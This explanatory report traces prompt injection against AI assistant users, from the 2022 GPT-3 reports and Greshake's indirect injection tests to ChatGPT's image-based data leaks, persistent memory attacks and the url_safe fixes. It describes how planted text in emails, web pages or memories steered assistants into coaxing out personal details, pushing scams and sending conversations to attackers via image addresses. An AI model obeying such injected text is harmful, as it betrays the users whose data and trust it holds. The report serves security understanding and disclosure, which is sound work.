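# Attacks on the users of AI assistants, and how developers and security researchers have responded

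## How an AI assistant exposes the person using it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a product built on a language model that answers a person's requests, often with access to the web, files or accounts. An assistant that also takes actions for its user, such as browsing, sending mail or buying, is an agent. Both become more useful as people connect them to more of their accounts and data, but these connections also create risk. An attacker who can steer the assistant, or get into the account behind it, may reach the user's correspondence, money and files.

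### Three routes to the user

Attackers can reach the user through the content the assistant reads, the account and software around it, or the user's trust in its answers. A single attack may combine these routes, but each bypasses a different protection.

Attacks through the content an assistant reads are specific to language models. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight. An attacker wrote one of them, and its text misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user or developer that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is called indirect when the text is in content that the assistant reads for its user, such as an email, a web page or a file.

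An attack through the user's account or the software around the assistant need not involve the model. An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, browser sessions and other secrets from a device. If one of those secrets opens a chat account, the thief can read the conversations stored there, however well the developer has trained the model. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a warning about the software, that one phishing link could have let an attacker use OpenAI's agent-building tool to create malicious agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious tool server that silently extracts sensitive data. A tool server is a program that offers an agent extra functions, and the agent cannot distinguish the malicious one from a legitimate one. This attack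 fits two routes, because it works through instructions in the server's tool descriptions, which the model reads.

Some attacks depend on the user believing the assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an example from the security company Barracuda, in which an invoice email caused an assistant to add to its summary a false priority action to change a supplier's payment details. The harm comes when an employee acts on the summary and wires money to the attacker; no data leaves the assistant. Barracuda also analysed a campaign whose emails combined an ordinary phishing lure for the human reader with a prompt injection for the assistant, which could then present the message as legitimate or urgent. The campaign shows that attackers have tried this combination, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

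Trust also matters when an agent asks permission before it acts. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic's more worrying interpretation is that people pay less attention to each prompt the more prompts they see.

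### Why a model can mistake outside text for an instruction

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. Before the model answers, the assistant's software combines the developer's standing rules (the system prompt), the user's request and any document, email or web page it has fetched into one sequence of tokens. The system prompt usually comes first. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) locates the weakness in this arrangement, because the model processes everything as a single stream and nothing at run time separates trusted instructions from untrusted content.

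*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers usually use tags to divide a model's input into roles such as system, user, assistant and tool. Each role is supposed to carry a different level of authority. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat tool output, such as the text of a web page, as information and never as instructions. But the tags sit in the same stream as the text they label, and the model respects them only because it has learned to. When Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to measure which role a model internally assigned to a piece of text, they found that how the text sounded influenced the role more than its tag did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

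Labels therefore help, but they don't reliably prevent attacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a "hard security boundary".

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Programs use SQL to query databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker types something into a web form that the database then runs as a command. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted material. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison misleads engineers who rely on it. A database separates instructions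 from data, so programmers can use parameterised queries to guarantee that it will never run a visitor's input as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar separation in operating systems, which can keep code in memory that programs may execute but not overwrite, and data in memory that they may overwrite but not execute. A language model has no such distinction to enforce because, as David C explains, it only ever predicts the "next token".

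This flaw belongs to the architecture that current assistants share, and a different architecture might avoid it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a theorem about models that put trusted and untrusted text through the same computation. The theorem does not cover designs that process the two in separate pipelines and let them meet only through a restricted interface. Even with such a design, some danger would remain. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data can spoil an agent's work even if the agent obeys no outside instruction, for example by supplying a wrong value that the agent passes to a tool.

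Security people also disagree about what prompt injection most resembles. OpenAI calls it a type of social engineering, like phishing with the AI as its target, which suggests making the model harder to fool. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into misusing them. His comparison suggests limiting what the model has access to. Developers have tried both approaches, but David C thinks a complete fix may never come, and eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* quotes OpenAI as saying the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

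### One request, from inbox to answer

Suppose an office worker types "summarise my inbox" into Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail and documents. The request itself is not risky. At this point the conversation contains only the user's words and the developer's rules.

Copilot then carries out a step Microsoft calls grounding, in which it looks up relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to the organisation's data. For this request it looks up the worker's recent emails. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists many other possible sources, including files, chats, meetings, attachments and the web. Outside text enters at this step. Copilot retrieves only what the worker already has permission to see, which keeps the worker out of a colleague's files but doesn't block a hostile email, because the worker is allowed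 to read any message a stranger sends to the worker's address.

The software then adds the retrieved emails to the prompt and sends it to the model, which receives the stranger's sentences and the worker's request as one sequence. If the model treats a sentence in the stranger's email as an instruction, it may search for something the worker never asked about, or write a summary that suits the stranger.

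Microsoft describes a post-processing stage before the model's response reaches the screen. This stage includes security, compliance and privacy reviews, further calls to Microsoft Graph, and the generation of commands. The reviews may catch an attack. The further calls can bring in more text, and the commands may turn the model's response into actions.

Data could leave at the final step, when the app displays the answer. Security researchers use the term outbound channel for any feature that can carry data out of the assistant, such as loading an image, opening a link or sending mail. Displaying plain text sends nothing to anyone but the user, but to display an image from the web, the app has to contact the server that holds it, and that request can carry data. If the app loads the image unprompted, the attack is zero-click, meaning that it works without the victim mistakenly clicking or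 approving anything. An agent with permission to send mail has a more obvious channel. Sending a user's data to someone else without authorisation is called data exfiltration.

### Willison's three conditions for data theft

In June 2025 Willison reduced this pattern to three conditions, which he called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data to the outside.

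The theft requires all three conditions. An assistant with no private data has nothing worth stealing. If no untrusted content reaches the model, the attacker cannot give it instructions. Without an outbound channel, the model may follow the attacker's instructions completely and even put the user's secrets in its answer, but they go no further than the user's own screen. The rule is practical because a developer can prevent the theft by removing any one condition, without solving prompt injection or even noticing that an injection has occurred.

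Willison listed fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and three more from the weeks before his essay. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. The models still handled hostile text much as they had before.

Removing a condition is difficult, though. Closing one outbound channel achieves little if another stays open, and Willison considers the possible channels almost limitless. The conditions also tend to occur together. An inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since anyone who knows the address can write to it, and many mail tools can send as well as read. Users can meet all the conditions without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages people to mix tools from different makers,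 so no single company can check the combination.

The personal agents of late 2026 meet all three conditions by design. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the user connects. Since 2 December, a Dot can also sign in to websites with the user's saved logins, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves a login once, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, for the user, and states that its protections reduce the risk from malicious instructions but "do not eliminate it". Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that any agent like Muse, Meta's competitor to Dots, "will sometimes be attacked via the data it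 reads", and that Meta designed the surrounding system on that assumption. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says an agent to handle email and bills would be welcome, but does not trust the available ones with email, banking or health records.

Willison's rule covers only data theft. In a test that eWeek describes, a planted email stole no data but caused OpenAI's browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user wanted an out-of-office reply. The rule also doesn't cover the false payment instruction in the invoice summary, which needs no outbound channel because the user carries it out.

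### Jailbreaks and other crimes with AI

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make a model break its rules, for example to obtain dangerous instructions that the developer has trained it to withhold. Any victim of a jailbreak is somebody else, whereas an indirect prompt injection targets the user, who may never learn that an attacker took part.

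Willison (2024) distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. Willison observed that developers who equate the two tend to dismiss injection as a matter of embarrassing outputs, and so leave their own customers exposed. Researchers define the terms differently, but for the user's safety, what matters is who wrote the hostile text. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, and Ahmed and colleagues treat some role-play attacks as "direct" injection.

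Criminals also use AI to write phishing messages or malware, and the targets may never have used an assistant. Chu's survey excludes this misuse as the subject of a separate literature. A scam email written by a chatbot falls under that literature unless it also contains text meant for the recipient's assistant, which makes it an attack on an assistant user.

### How researchers report and rate flaws

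Much of what the public knows about these attacks comes from researchers who found flaws before criminals were known to have used them. Most of these researchers follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the developer and publish it after a fix or an agreed delay. This gives the developer time to protect users and a reason to do so quickly, since the flaw will become public.

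A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Each entry has a number, made up of the year and a serial number, so that researchers, companies and customers can identify the same flaw. The CVSS score is a standard rating of severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical. It reflects how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much damage follows. A high score does not mean that anyone has used the flaw.

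A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers for flaws that fall within its stated scope, and a researcher whose finding lies outside it may earn nothing. OpenAI rewards reports of prompt injection that show a realistic path to exposing user data. Meta opened its Muse programme to everyone on 8 September 2026. It offers awards of up to $300,000, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

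## The first warnings about injected instructions, 2022 to early 2023

Prompt injection was first publicly documented in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and let other companies build into their products. A company wrote an instruction, its software added the user's text, and GPT-3 responded to both together. In early 2022, ChatGPT did not yet exist, and GPT-3 could not open anyone's email or files.

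### Preamble's private report

On 3 May 2022 Jonathan Rodriguez Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety start-up, reported a flaw in GPT-3 to OpenAI. When a developer instructed the model to classify a piece of text, words planted in that text could override the instruction and determine the label.

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) gives the dates of its exchange with OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed receipt of the report within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and, on 19 May, proposed ways to reduce the risk. It lists no other reply from OpenAI. This is only Preamble's account, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI investigated the flaw internally or changed anything.

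Preamble's staff and Hezekiah Branch of Tufts University then called the flaw a "major security vulnerability" in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), submitted to a public archive on 5 September. In their GPT-3 example, the model ranked the planted label above the correct one by a margin of nearly 14%. They also tried 40 hostile prompts on three older models that fill in a missing word, and reported success rates of 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% for both RoBERTa and ALBERT. Standard automatic measures of text quality mostly failed to detect the change, because a sentence with one wrong word is still very similar to the original.

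Jeremy McHugh, Preamble's chief executive, recalled in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that he had called the method "command injection" in a patent application, after older attacks that slip commands into a program's input. He also recalled that Preamble kept the method private because it was so simple and effective, but saw no critical threat to customers while models had no access to company data. This account sounds milder than the 2022 paper, though both could describe a serious flaw in a model with little access.

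McHugh argued that prompt injection became possible only once developers trained models to follow instructions. This is plausible for GPT-3, but Branch and colleagues also tested BERT and related models, which had no such training. A planted word may sway these fill-in-the-blank models for a simpler reason, so the researchers may have measured two different weaknesses.

### Goodside's examples and the Remoteli.io bot

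Few people noticed the problem until Riley Goodside, a data scientist at the company Copy.ai, posted examples on Twitter a week after the paper. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction, and the model followed the instruction instead of translating it. The same thing happened when he warned the model that the text might be meant to trick it.

On 12 September, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that it was a security exploit. Companies were already building products that combined their own instructions with text from strangers. He showed that an attacker could also make GPT-3 reveal the developer's instructions, which a start-up might regard as a trade secret.

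Three days later, Twitter users tried it on a working product. The remote-jobs site Remoteli.io ran a GPT-3 bot that replied to tweets about remote work. By putting instructions in their tweets, people got the bot to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer and to threaten the president. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, later recorded the case. The bot held no private data, so the attack mainly embarrassed its operator.

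Preamble published its May report on 22 September. Cefalu explained the decision the next day in a comment on security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). He cited the month's news coverage and said people had now used the attack outside a test. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with making the flaw public, although Preamble's paper had appeared a week before Goodside's posts.

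### Why the cure for SQL injection did not carry over

Willison's comparison with SQL injection suggested a fix, the parameterised query. The programmer writes the database command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, and the database uses that text only as a value to fill the gap.

Willison hoped OpenAI would offer separate inputs for the instruction and the data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one of OpenAI's text-editing models already worked this way. But injections in its data field still succeeded. Presumably the fields were separate only for the developer, and the model still interpreted both as language.

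A security engineer known as Glyph explained why a better interface might not help. SQL injection exploits a syntax mistake and can be fixed by correcting that mistake. Ordinary language has no formal syntax that marks a sentence as a command, so there is no equivalent mistake to correct.

People proposed other remedies within days. Goodside suggested placing the untrusted text in a strict quoted format, but another user soon got around it. Others suggested using a second AI model to detect attacks, but an example showed that hostile text could mislead that model too.

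In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that by 16 September his amusement was turning to "genuine concern". He argued that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is not good enough, because attackers can keep trying until something gets through, and the only skill they need is writing a sentence. He also argued that developers could not prove a defence works by testing it, since a new version of the model might interpret the same words differently. In April 2023 he added to his first post that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

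Some people supported building the separation of instructions and data into the model itself. Cefalu commented on Schneier's post that Preamble was promoting the phrase "Harvard Architecture Language Model", named after computers that keep instructions and data in separate memories. McHugh recalled a related design that divided the model's input into trusted and untrusted tokens. These were only proposals, and developers had no such model to use.

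In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro found in *Ignore Previous Prompt* that attacks succeeded more often against the more capable models they tested, which suggested that waiting for better models was unlikely to help either.

### Greshake and colleagues move the attacker out of the conversation

In all these cases, the attacker wrote directly to the model. That changed once developers connected models to search engines. In February 2023, Microsoft's new search assistant, Bing Chat, looked up a user who had criticised it online, read the criticism and gave him hostile replies. Nobody had planned this, but a group of German researchers saw that an attacker could cause such behaviour deliberately.

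On 23 February, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named the attack indirect prompt injection in *More than you've asked for*. They tested it mainly on a mock assistant built on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and did not yet have results from Bing Chat. By May they had revised the paper and renamed it *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). The revised version added tests on Bing Chat, which ran on the newer GPT-4, and on a mock assistant that used GPT-4 directly.

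The attacker has no access to the victim's conversation and no control over the model. They only have to place text where the assistant will read it, such as in a web page that turns up in a search, an email sent to the victim, or code that a programmer downloads. They could also trick people into pasting the text into a chat.

The researchers grouped the possible harms by adapting existing lists of cyber threats. Their tests on Bing Chat covered several of these harms, but they produced others only in the mock assistant.

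| Harm | What the compromised assistant did | Where they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | Coaxed the user into giving a real name and tried to pass it on | Bing Chat and mock assistant |
| Fraud | Urged the user to claim a fake gift card through a link | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Recommended a harmful link, for example as a browser update | Bing Chat |
| Spread | Forwarded the hostile email to the user's contacts | Mock assistant only |
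| Lasting control | Fetched new orders from the attacker, or picked up the injection again from its saved notes | Mock assistant only |
| Tampered code | Suggested code that the attacker had influenced | GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant |
| Manipulation | Gave false summaries, hid a newspaper's reporting or slanted political answers | Bing Chat |
| Disruption | Stalled, or ran useless searches | Bing Chat |

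In one data-gathering test, a researcher playing a journalist asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans, job and pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community. The name was disguised inside the link's address, so clicking would have sent it to the attacker. The planted instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and they suggested no topics or techniques. An attacker could therefore leave the details of a scam to the assistant, which could adapt them to each victim.

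In the same tests, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but similar text worked when it came from a web page. Microsoft seemed to be filtering users' messages and the model's answers, but not the outside content the model read.

The strength of this evidence varies by test. The mock assistant's tools returned prepared content and could not contact real systems, so the self-spreading email never left the experiment. Bing Chat was a real product, but the researchers kept their hostile pages off the public web to avoid harming other users. Instead, they opened the pages from their own computer in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read them through a sidebar. The attack on GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but was much weaker inside larger programs. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or to ChatGPT's plugins, which connected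 the chatbot to outside services.

The researchers also played the victims themselves. They measured no success rates, did not study whether ordinary users would be fooled, and admitted that some of the model's false claims were blatant. Still, their attack texts often worked on the first attempt. In the February version of the paper, the older model often failed to ask for the name or to send it on, whereas in the later version Bing Chat usually kept to the attacker's goal for the whole conversation. Greshake and colleagues had predicted that better models would also be better at following hostile instructions.

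### Curiosity, concern and the first responses

In September 2022 much of the press treated prompt injection as a joke. Gizmodo collected the bot's funniest replies. The Register's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bot bad manners* (2022) was also light in tone, but warned that the exploit could do more than Goodside's harmless example. Ars Technica wrote that it might mostly make a bot or its owner look foolish. Willison himself told the site that it probably didn't matter if only the person using the tool saw the output, which was a reasonable view given the products available that autumn.

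People with a security background were quicker to recognize a familiar kind of flaw. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) grouped prompt injection with the many exploits in which a program mistakes a user's data for an instruction. The first reader to comment on Schneier's post compared it to Microsoft Word macros, small programs inside documents that attackers had long abused. In December 2022, Selvi, writing for the security firm NCC Group, described it as a new vulnerability. In March 2023, Schneier's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) brought Greshake's paper to his readers.

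The developers said less in public. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo in September 2022, and did not respond to Vice's questions about Bing Chat in March 2023. Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but conceded that it was a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer a model.

In Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, Microsoft said it was taking "appropriate action" and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. It also advised customers to be careful with personal information. Greshake noted on the demonstration's page that users had to allow Bing Chat to see their open websites, and that Microsoft was blocking the chatbot from reading pages hosted on GitHub. Such a block does not stop hostile text on other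 sites. Greshake expected that Microsoft would have to make Bing less useful until researchers found stronger protection.

OpenAI released its first technical response at the start of March 2023, when it opened ChatGPT to outside developers. OpenAI (2023) described ChatML, a format that labels each message with its source, and hoped that it would help to "eventually solve injections". Developers had previously sent the model one unstructured string, in which a user could forge the labels. OpenAI compared this problem to SQL injection and addressed it by having developers send messages as structured data. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained its models on only a few system messages, so examples in the user's messages influenced them much more. The document's examples also had no label for a web page written by a stranger.

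In May 2023, OpenAI's training materials for developers recommended delimiters, marks placed around untrusted text, as a defense against prompt injection. Willison (2023) wrote in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* that this was the first solution he knew OpenAI had published, and "it's a bad one!"

Meanwhile, developers kept connecting models to more data. In the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Google announced its chatbot Bard, Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins. Greshake's team presented its warning at Black Hat, a large security conference, in the summer of 2023. In the team's Bing Chat test, the user still had to click a link, but Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* soon described a leak through an image that the browser loaded automatically.

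## The ChatGPT image leak and its repair, 2023 to 2026

Like Bing Chat, ChatGPT could send a user's data to a stranger just by displaying an image. OpenAI learned of the flaw in April 2023 and at first declined to change anything. It introduced a partial fix that December, then spent two more years extending the fix to other apps and closing gaps that researchers found.

### How loading an image sends data

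Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the app converts into a formatted page. Markdown identifies an image by its web address, so the app requests the image from that address, and the server's owner can record the request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that an address can also contain private information, such as an email address or the title of a document.

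An app that loads images from any server can therefore leak data. If a prompt injection makes the model write an image address containing part of the conversation, the app sends that part to the attacker when it displays the answer. The user may not notice, because the image can be a single transparent pixel. As in most of the cases Willison listed, the developer can prevent this leak without solving prompt injection, here by limiting which images the app loads.

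Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who publishes the blog Embrace The Red, found the flaw in eleven products, including ones from Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Discord. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes it as one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models.

### The reports of spring 2023

Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, independently discovered the ChatGPT leak, according to SecurityWeek. In Samoilenko's version, a user copies text from a hostile website, which secretly adds instructions to the copied text. Once the user pastes it into ChatGPT, the model's answers include an invisible image that sends parts of the conversation to the attacker. This could continue for the rest of the chat.

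Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* reports that the attack sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the input is the same. He could easily extract the user's earlier messages or code, but found it very difficult to extract passwords. He thought that users were responsible for checking what they paste, but also that OpenAI shouldn't allow ChatGPT to reply with the kind of images used in the attack. On 14 April, Willison (2023) drew attention to the report in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.

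Rehberger had reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI the next day. He warned OpenAI that its upcoming plugins would make the attack possible remotely, since ChatGPT could then read a hostile web page without the user pasting anything. According to his *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI replied that displaying these images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* gives OpenAI's formal decision as "won't fix", although Rehberger rated the flaw high on CVSS.

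Microsoft treated the same report as a security problem. Rehberger had shown that a comment or advertisement on a web page could make Bing Chat leak other information from that page. On 15 June, Microsoft told him it had implemented a fix. However, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, which he wrote for Embrace The Red almost three years later, dates the fix to May.

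Microsoft's fix used a Content Security Policy, a rule that a website sends to the browser to limit where a page may load content from. Embrace The Red lists four Bing addresses from which the policy still allowed images, so Bing Chat could still show pictures it had created. An attacker might still take control of Bing Chat's answer, but the browser enforces the policy whatever the model writes, so it would not request an image from the attacker's server. Rehberger's earlier tests stopped working, although he couldn't tell whether Microsoft had made other changes.

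Anthropic chose a different fix for Claude, which stopped loading these images until the user clicked "Show Image". Rehberger had reported the flaw on 12 July 2023, and Anthropic closed the report two weeks later. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* calls the fix imperfect but sufficient to stop the automatic leak.

ChatGPT remained vulnerable to the attack as OpenAI gave it more abilities. On 23 September, Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft describing further techniques and received only an automated reply, according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. By October, users could upload pictures for ChatGPT to interpret, and he showed that instructions inside a picture could trigger the same leak. Willison was surprised that this worked because he had assumed OpenAI would block images from outside servers.

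### A custom GPT that asked for passwords

In November 2023, OpenAI began letting paying customers create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions that other people could use. An attacker could then exploit the image leak without prompt injection, by building a GPT and writing its instructions.

Rehberger built a GPT named "The Thief" to demonstrate the danger. It offered to play tic-tac-toe, but first asked for the user's email address, supposedly to personalise the game, and for a password, supposedly for security. A hidden image then sent both to his server. OpenAI's review blocked him from publishing the first version but accepted a revised one. Rehberger made it available only to people with the link, so that it wouldn't appear in OpenAI's planned GPT store.

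Rehberger reported the GPT to OpenAI on 13 November. Two days later OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two further enquiries, according to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*. He published his findings on 12 December.

The following week he demonstrated the GPT live with a volunteer and received details of the volunteer's conversation on his server. The next day he noticed that ChatGPT had begun to check image addresses. The timing suggests that publicity may have led OpenAI to act sooner, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. SecurityWeek had asked OpenAI for comment but had not received a response when it published its article.

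### The first address check

OpenAI's check, url_safe, ran on its server, whereas the browser enforced Microsoft's rule. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web app sent the image's address to that server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. The app did not load images from addresses classified as unsafe.

This allowed ChatGPT to keep showing images from around the web, but small amounts of data could still get out, and OpenAI did not publish how it decided which addresses were safe. Researchers could study url_safe only by trying addresses and looking at the results, whereas anyone can read a website's Content Security Policy. Rehberger found some results hard to explain, since the check approved one image on his own site and rejected another very similar one.

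Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* nevertheless described the check as a step in the right direction. Willison (2023), writing under the same title, called it a "half-baked solution" and found it odd that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked all images from outside servers.

The check also ran only if an app requested it. The web app did so from December 2023, but the iPhone app did not, so the original attack still worked there. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had designed it this way so that answers could appear on the screen as the model wrote them. He recommended running the check on OpenAI's server instead, which would protect every app at once.

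### Persistent memory in the macOS app

OpenAI released a ChatGPT app for macOS in 2024, again without the check. By then ChatGPT was also gaining a memory feature, which stores facts about the user and adds them to later conversations. OpenAI introduced it in February 2024 and had extended it to free and paying users by September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

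ChatGPT's memory feature made the image leak much more serious because an attack could now outlast the chat in which it began. Rehberger showed that a single encounter with a hostile website or document could cause ChatGPT to save the attacker's instructions as a memory. In the macOS app, every new conversation then began with those instructions, and ChatGPT kept sending the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker.

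OpenAI's first response again depended on how it classified the problem. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that outsiders could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration of the complete attack, including the continuing theft of conversations. OpenAI fixed the leak in September, and he disclosed it publicly on the 20th. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* states that the iOS and macOS apps received the url_safe check that month, about nine months after the web app.

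The fix blocked the channel that carried data out of the app, but a website could still plant a false memory that could mislead the user in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* therefore advised people to review their stored memories regularly and delete any that looked suspicious. Rehberger also recommended that ChatGPT ask for confirmation before saving a memory.

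### Gaps in the check, 2024 and 2025

Once all the main apps had the check, researchers began looking for flaws in it. In October 2024 Rehberger reported several cases in which url_safe approved addresses that an attacker could use to receive data. He presented the research at the Black Hat Europe security conference.

Tenable, a security company, also found a way to bypass ChatGPT's url_safe mechanism and sent OpenAI a full report on 10 December 2024. OpenAI acknowledged the report the same day and added another person to the conversation on 3 January. The log in Tenable's advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, lists six requests for an update between 17 December and 4 March, but no substantive answer. Tenable published the advisory with the flaw unresolved and rated the flaw's severity as medium.

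In 2025, Rehberger found that some of the gaps he had reported the previous October were still open. More data was at risk because ChatGPT had begun to include details of a user's recent conversations in its system prompt. An attacker could use a hostile PDF or web page to steal information from chats that took place before the attack.

Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* urged OpenAI to tighten the check, publish the list of sites it trusted, and let business customers adjust the settings. Rehberger had asked OpenAI about the repair several times over the previous month without getting an update. He published the finding but withheld the text of the attack. He had noticed that the check was no longer visible in the app, which suggested that OpenAI was already changing it.

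OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. Rehberger later wrote that this stopped the attacks he had shown at Black Hat Europe and in a series of disclosures that summer.

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published on 5 November 2025, described seven flaws and techniques, including the gap from its earlier advisory. Some of the attacks exposed private information from saved memories and past chats. ChatGPT gave much of its web browsing to a separate model that had no access to this information, which should have kept the information away from hostile pages. But the main model read the separate model's answers, and Tenable showed that those answers could contain hostile instructions.

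Tenable said it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. It did most of the research on the older GPT-4o model but confirmed that several of the attacks still worked with GPT-5. It did not say which flaws remained unfixed or when it had last tested them, so the report doesn't show exactly how much the August changes achieved.

*ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, shows more clearly that the rules for opening links were incomplete. Radware told OpenAI about another gap in them on 26 September 2025, and reports that OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

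### How quickly the developers responded

The dates below come from the researchers who reported the flaws. The developers may have started work earlier than these records show.

| Product and problem | Reported | Fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, image leak | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 2 weeks |
| Bing Chat, image leak | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | Up to 10 weeks |
| ChatGPT web app, image leak | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, partial | 8 months |
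| ChatGPT macOS app, leak through memory | June 2024 | September 2024 | 3 months |
| ChatGPT, Rehberger's gaps in url_safe | October 2024 | About August 2025 | 10 months |
| ChatGPT, Radware's gap in the link rules | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 12 weeks |

Microsoft and OpenAI received reports of the same problem a day apart. Microsoft fixed the leak in Bing Chat within ten weeks, while OpenAI took more than eight months to produce a partial fix for one version of ChatGPT. Microsoft was slower to fix a different leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which required the user to click a link. Rehberger found that leak in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

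The recorded reasons for OpenAI's delay are brief and come from Rehberger's accounts of its replies. OpenAI considered the images a feature in April 2023, found his report on the custom GPT "Not Applicable" in November, and classed false memories as a model safety issue in 2024. Each time, it decided that he had not reported a security flaw it needed to fix. Rehberger also recalled that OpenAI had no bug bounty in early 2023, so he had to follow up on the first report by email.

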